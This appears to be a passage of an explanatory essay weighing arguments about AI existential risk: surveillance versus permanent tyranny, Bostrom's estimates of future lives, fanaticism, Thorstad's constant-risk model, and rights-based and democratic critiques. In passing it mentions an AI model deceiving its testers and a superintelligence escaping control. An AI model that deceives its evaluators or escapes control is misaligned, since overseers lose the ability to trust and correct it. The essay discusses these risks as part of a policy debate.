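Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny, so people who accept that definition can't treat a risk of such tyranny as a minor drawback of preventing extinction. They have to weigh the two risks together. Critics who oppose surveillance because it might be impossible to undo have accepted that irreversible losses deserve special weight, and extinction is the clearest example.

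Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%. A surveillance system would cut it to 4% but bring an 8% chance of permanent tyranny. If tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the system makes things worse, because the total risk of existential catastrophe rises from 10% to 12%. If tyranny would be only half as bad, the system is slightly better than nothing, because 4% plus half of 8% is 8%, which is less than the original 10%. Any chance of later overthrowing the tyrants would strengthen the case for the system.

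These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Still, the example shows that a government needs to forecast the possible effects of its precautions as well as the chance of extinction. P(doom) alone doesn't include the chance that those precautions lead to a lasting tyranny.

### Bostrom's calculation

The comparison changes if extinction costs trillions of times as much as anything that could happen to people now alive. Bostrom's 2013 paper starts with what he considers a cautious estimate of how many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, then

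1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives.

With ten thousand trillion (10¹⁶) lives at stake, reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom gives the same figure.

He then considers a future in which minds run on computers throughout space, with room for 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of 100 years. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right and reduces the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

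10⁵² × 1% × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Wenzlhuemer quotes Bostrom as saying that this is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives. Bostrom's own inputs give a result ten billion times larger. Correcting the error helps his argument, but it is a little alarming that an error this large makes no difference to the conclusion.

Wenzlhuemer compares the method to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several unknown quantities. He also cites Amanda Askell and Sven Neth, who use chaos theory to argue that the effects of our actions become harder to estimate the further ahead we look. Extinction is a partial exception because we can predict that it would be permanent, but knowing this doesn't help us determine whether 10¹⁶ people would otherwise have lived, or 10⁵², or far fewer.

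A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* explains a more technical objection. Bostrom calculates the value of reducing the risk over humanity's whole future, while people today mostly affect the risk in their own century. To reach all 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive 10 million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century, so humanity would have to become extraordinarily safe to achieve a reduction that sounds tiny.

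### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

Suppose a donor can either save a million lives for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰. On Bostrom's larger estimate, she should let the million people die, even though her money will almost certainly achieve nothing. Fanaticism is philosophers' name for the view that a small enough chance of a big enough reward outweighs any ordinary good. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in a 2009 dialogue, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a fantastic reward.

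In practice, almost anything the donor does might raise or lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰. A child she saves from malaria could grow up to prevent a war or start one. For effects this small, nobody has evidence that an AI safety grant does more good than a mosquito net, or that it does any good at all.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because rejecting it also has awkward implications. Suppose each step in a series of gambles multiplies the number of lives saved by a thousand and lowers the chance of success by a thousandth of its value. Every step looks like an improvement, but after 20,000 steps the chance of success is about one in 500 million. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject at least one of the steps leading to it.

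Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, say those below one in a billion. But suppose that each of a million inspectors lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion. Under this rule, we would ignore each inspector's contribution, although together they lower the risk by one in 10,000. The rule works better when applied to the whole inspection programme. A third proposal limits how good any outcome can be, so that no promised reward can outweigh everything else. But once a future is close to the limit, billions of additional happy lives hardly count.

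People worried about AI can also deny that their probabilities are tiny. Hubinger's estimate is more than 10%, far above 10⁻²⁰. But even if the risk is large, one donor may change it very little, while a government that could stop several companies at once might change it by a percentage point. The charge of fanaticism therefore weakens some arguments for donating more than it weakens arguments for regulation.

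### Counting only people now alive

The case for regulation can rest on people alive today, without counting trillions of future people. Lowering the risk of imminent extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they assess a regulation. At $10 million per death, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $3.4 trillion to a government that counted only its 340 million citizens.

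This argument avoids most of the objections to Bostrom's calculation, but it still needs evidence that a policy would lower the risk by that much. It also limits what we should sacrifice to lower the risk. If a safe superintelligence would prevent 40 million of the about 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by a year would lose as many lives as adding half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. The delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by more than that. Someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives would accept a delay of centuries for a much smaller reduction.

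The two ways of counting therefore lead to the same conclusion about precautions that require little sacrifice, but may lead to very different conclusions about a long halt. Counting only present people also gives less weight to a catastrophe in 2100, because most of them will have died by then.

### Thorstad's result

It seems obvious that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that this is often false if the risk is going to last. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, works as follows:

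1. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives is worth v.
2. If people survive this century, they can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one, with a value of v/r.
3. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r.
4. The gain is therefore (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The risk cancels out. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions an estimate of nearly one in five for this century, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The table compares a risk of that size with a lower and a higher one, when a policy removes a tenth of this century's risk:

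| Risk in every century | Risk this century with the policy | Expected centuries if people survive this one | Gain, in centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 50 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 18% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 45% | 2 | 0.1 |

When the risk is higher, the policy is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter. Under other assumptions, pessimism lowers the value of prevention. A policy that always removes one percentage point of risk gains half a century when the starting risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. The Uehiro Oxford Institute summarizes Thorstad as claiming that pessimism is at best irrelevant to whether prevention has astronomical value, and in most cases counts strongly against it.

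In this model, even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century. That is still a great deal, since it includes the lives of everyone now alive. The result undermines Bostrom's astronomical numbers, but not the argument based on people alive today.

Defenders reply that the high risk may be temporary, which is known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. People who survive this century can then expect about 1,000 more, so cutting this century's risk to 18% gains 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20%. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper says that for reducing the risk to have astronomical value, the dangerous period must last less than 50 centuries and the later risk must stay below 1% a century. But if the risk stayed at 20% for even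 20 centuries before falling to 0.1%, the same policy would gain only about 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none of them convincing. Wenzlhuemer lists them as growing wisdom, economic growth and the settlement of space. Another reason is that humanity might have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once, and a safe superintelligence could then protect people against other dangers. But the longtermist case then depends on an optimistic prediction. Someone who expects a 5% risk now and lasting safety afterwards has a much stronger longtermist reason to work on AI than someone who expects a 90% risk in every century.

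Defenders don't have to be sure that the risk will fall. Even a 1% chance that it later drops to one in a million per century makes the policy worth about 200 centuries. A constant risk of 20% is also a bold forecast, since it gives humanity about a one-in-70,000 chance of lasting 50 centuries. In the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a commenter named Trammell claimed in 2025 that others had refuted every important argument of this kind before Thorstad made it. That seems too harsh. Thorstad's model shows which prediction the longtermist case depends on, and people who give a P(doom) rarely say what they expect in later centuries.

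### Present harms and rights

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accepts that future people matter and that AI may bring long-term risks. It objects to multiplying even a 1% chance by a practically infinite number of future people, because no present concern can then compete. It also argues that people have rights that can't simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere, and that dignity gets too little weight because it is hard to put into a formula.

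Wenzlhuemer cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's dissertation as an example of where the arithmetic can lead. Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries deserves priority over saving lives in poor ones, because rich countries have more influence on the far future. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the method, but they can reject it and still fear extinction, because lives in Malawi and Norway count equally in the argument from present people.

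Appealing to rights doesn't clearly justify ignoring catastrophe either. If a worker has a right not to lose her job to a biased algorithm, she presumably also has a right not to be killed by a badly designed one. The hard cases concern money and attention. Loi and colleagues note that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, some of which could have bought mosquito nets. The survey evidence suggests that warnings about catastrophe don't make people worry less about present harms, but it doesn't show how a foundation should divide its budget.

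Loi and colleagues also suggest that violations of rights could lead to catastrophe by weakening democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against serious threats. They admit this needs more research. If they are right, protecting rights also reduces existential risk, and forecasters who consider only misaligned machines overlook one source of that risk.

### People who did not choose the risk

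A farmer in Kenya would die in an AI catastrophe as surely as the head of an AI company, but she owns no shares in the company and has no vote on what it builds. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group dominates the study of existential risk. They called its outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to utilitarianism, longtermism and the hope of transforming humanity through technology. They wanted researchers to draw on a wider range of values and make their policy recommendations more democratic.

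People who issue warnings can answer that the farmer can't object to a danger she has never heard of. That justifies telling her about the danger, but not deciding for her what to do about it. Precautions raise the same problem, because a patient who might have been cured never agreed to a delay. Maheshwari points out that humanity has no procedure for making decisions, so any choice attributed to "humanity" is made by particular governments or companies.

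More democracy would help with some questions more than others. A citizens' assembly is well placed to say how much risk people should accept in exchange for new medicines, but it would need experts to find out whether a model is deceiving its testers. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is a good reason not to choose all of those experts from a single movement.

### Who defines catastrophe

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to eugenics and argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI. According to Wenzlhuemer, Gebru and Torres think the movements use stories about utopia and extinction to justify giving more power to a few people.

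The history may explain why some people find certain futures attractive, but it can't show whether a superintelligence would escape control. The label also groups people building AGI with people who want to ban it. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks that engineers can test for safety, instead of a machine meant to do everything. Soares fears extinction, a concern they regard as a distraction, but he too wants companies to stop trying to build such a machine.

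Loi and colleagues argue that concentrating on extinction creates an "illusion of neutrality". It looks impartial because nearly everyone opposes extinction, but it draws attention away from questions on which people disagree. That agreement is a good reason to act against extinction, but it doesn't extend to everything Bostrom's definition covers. Forecasters could therefore publish separate estimates for extinction, permanent tyranny and lost technological potential. Someone with no wish to settle other galaxies could then use only the first two.
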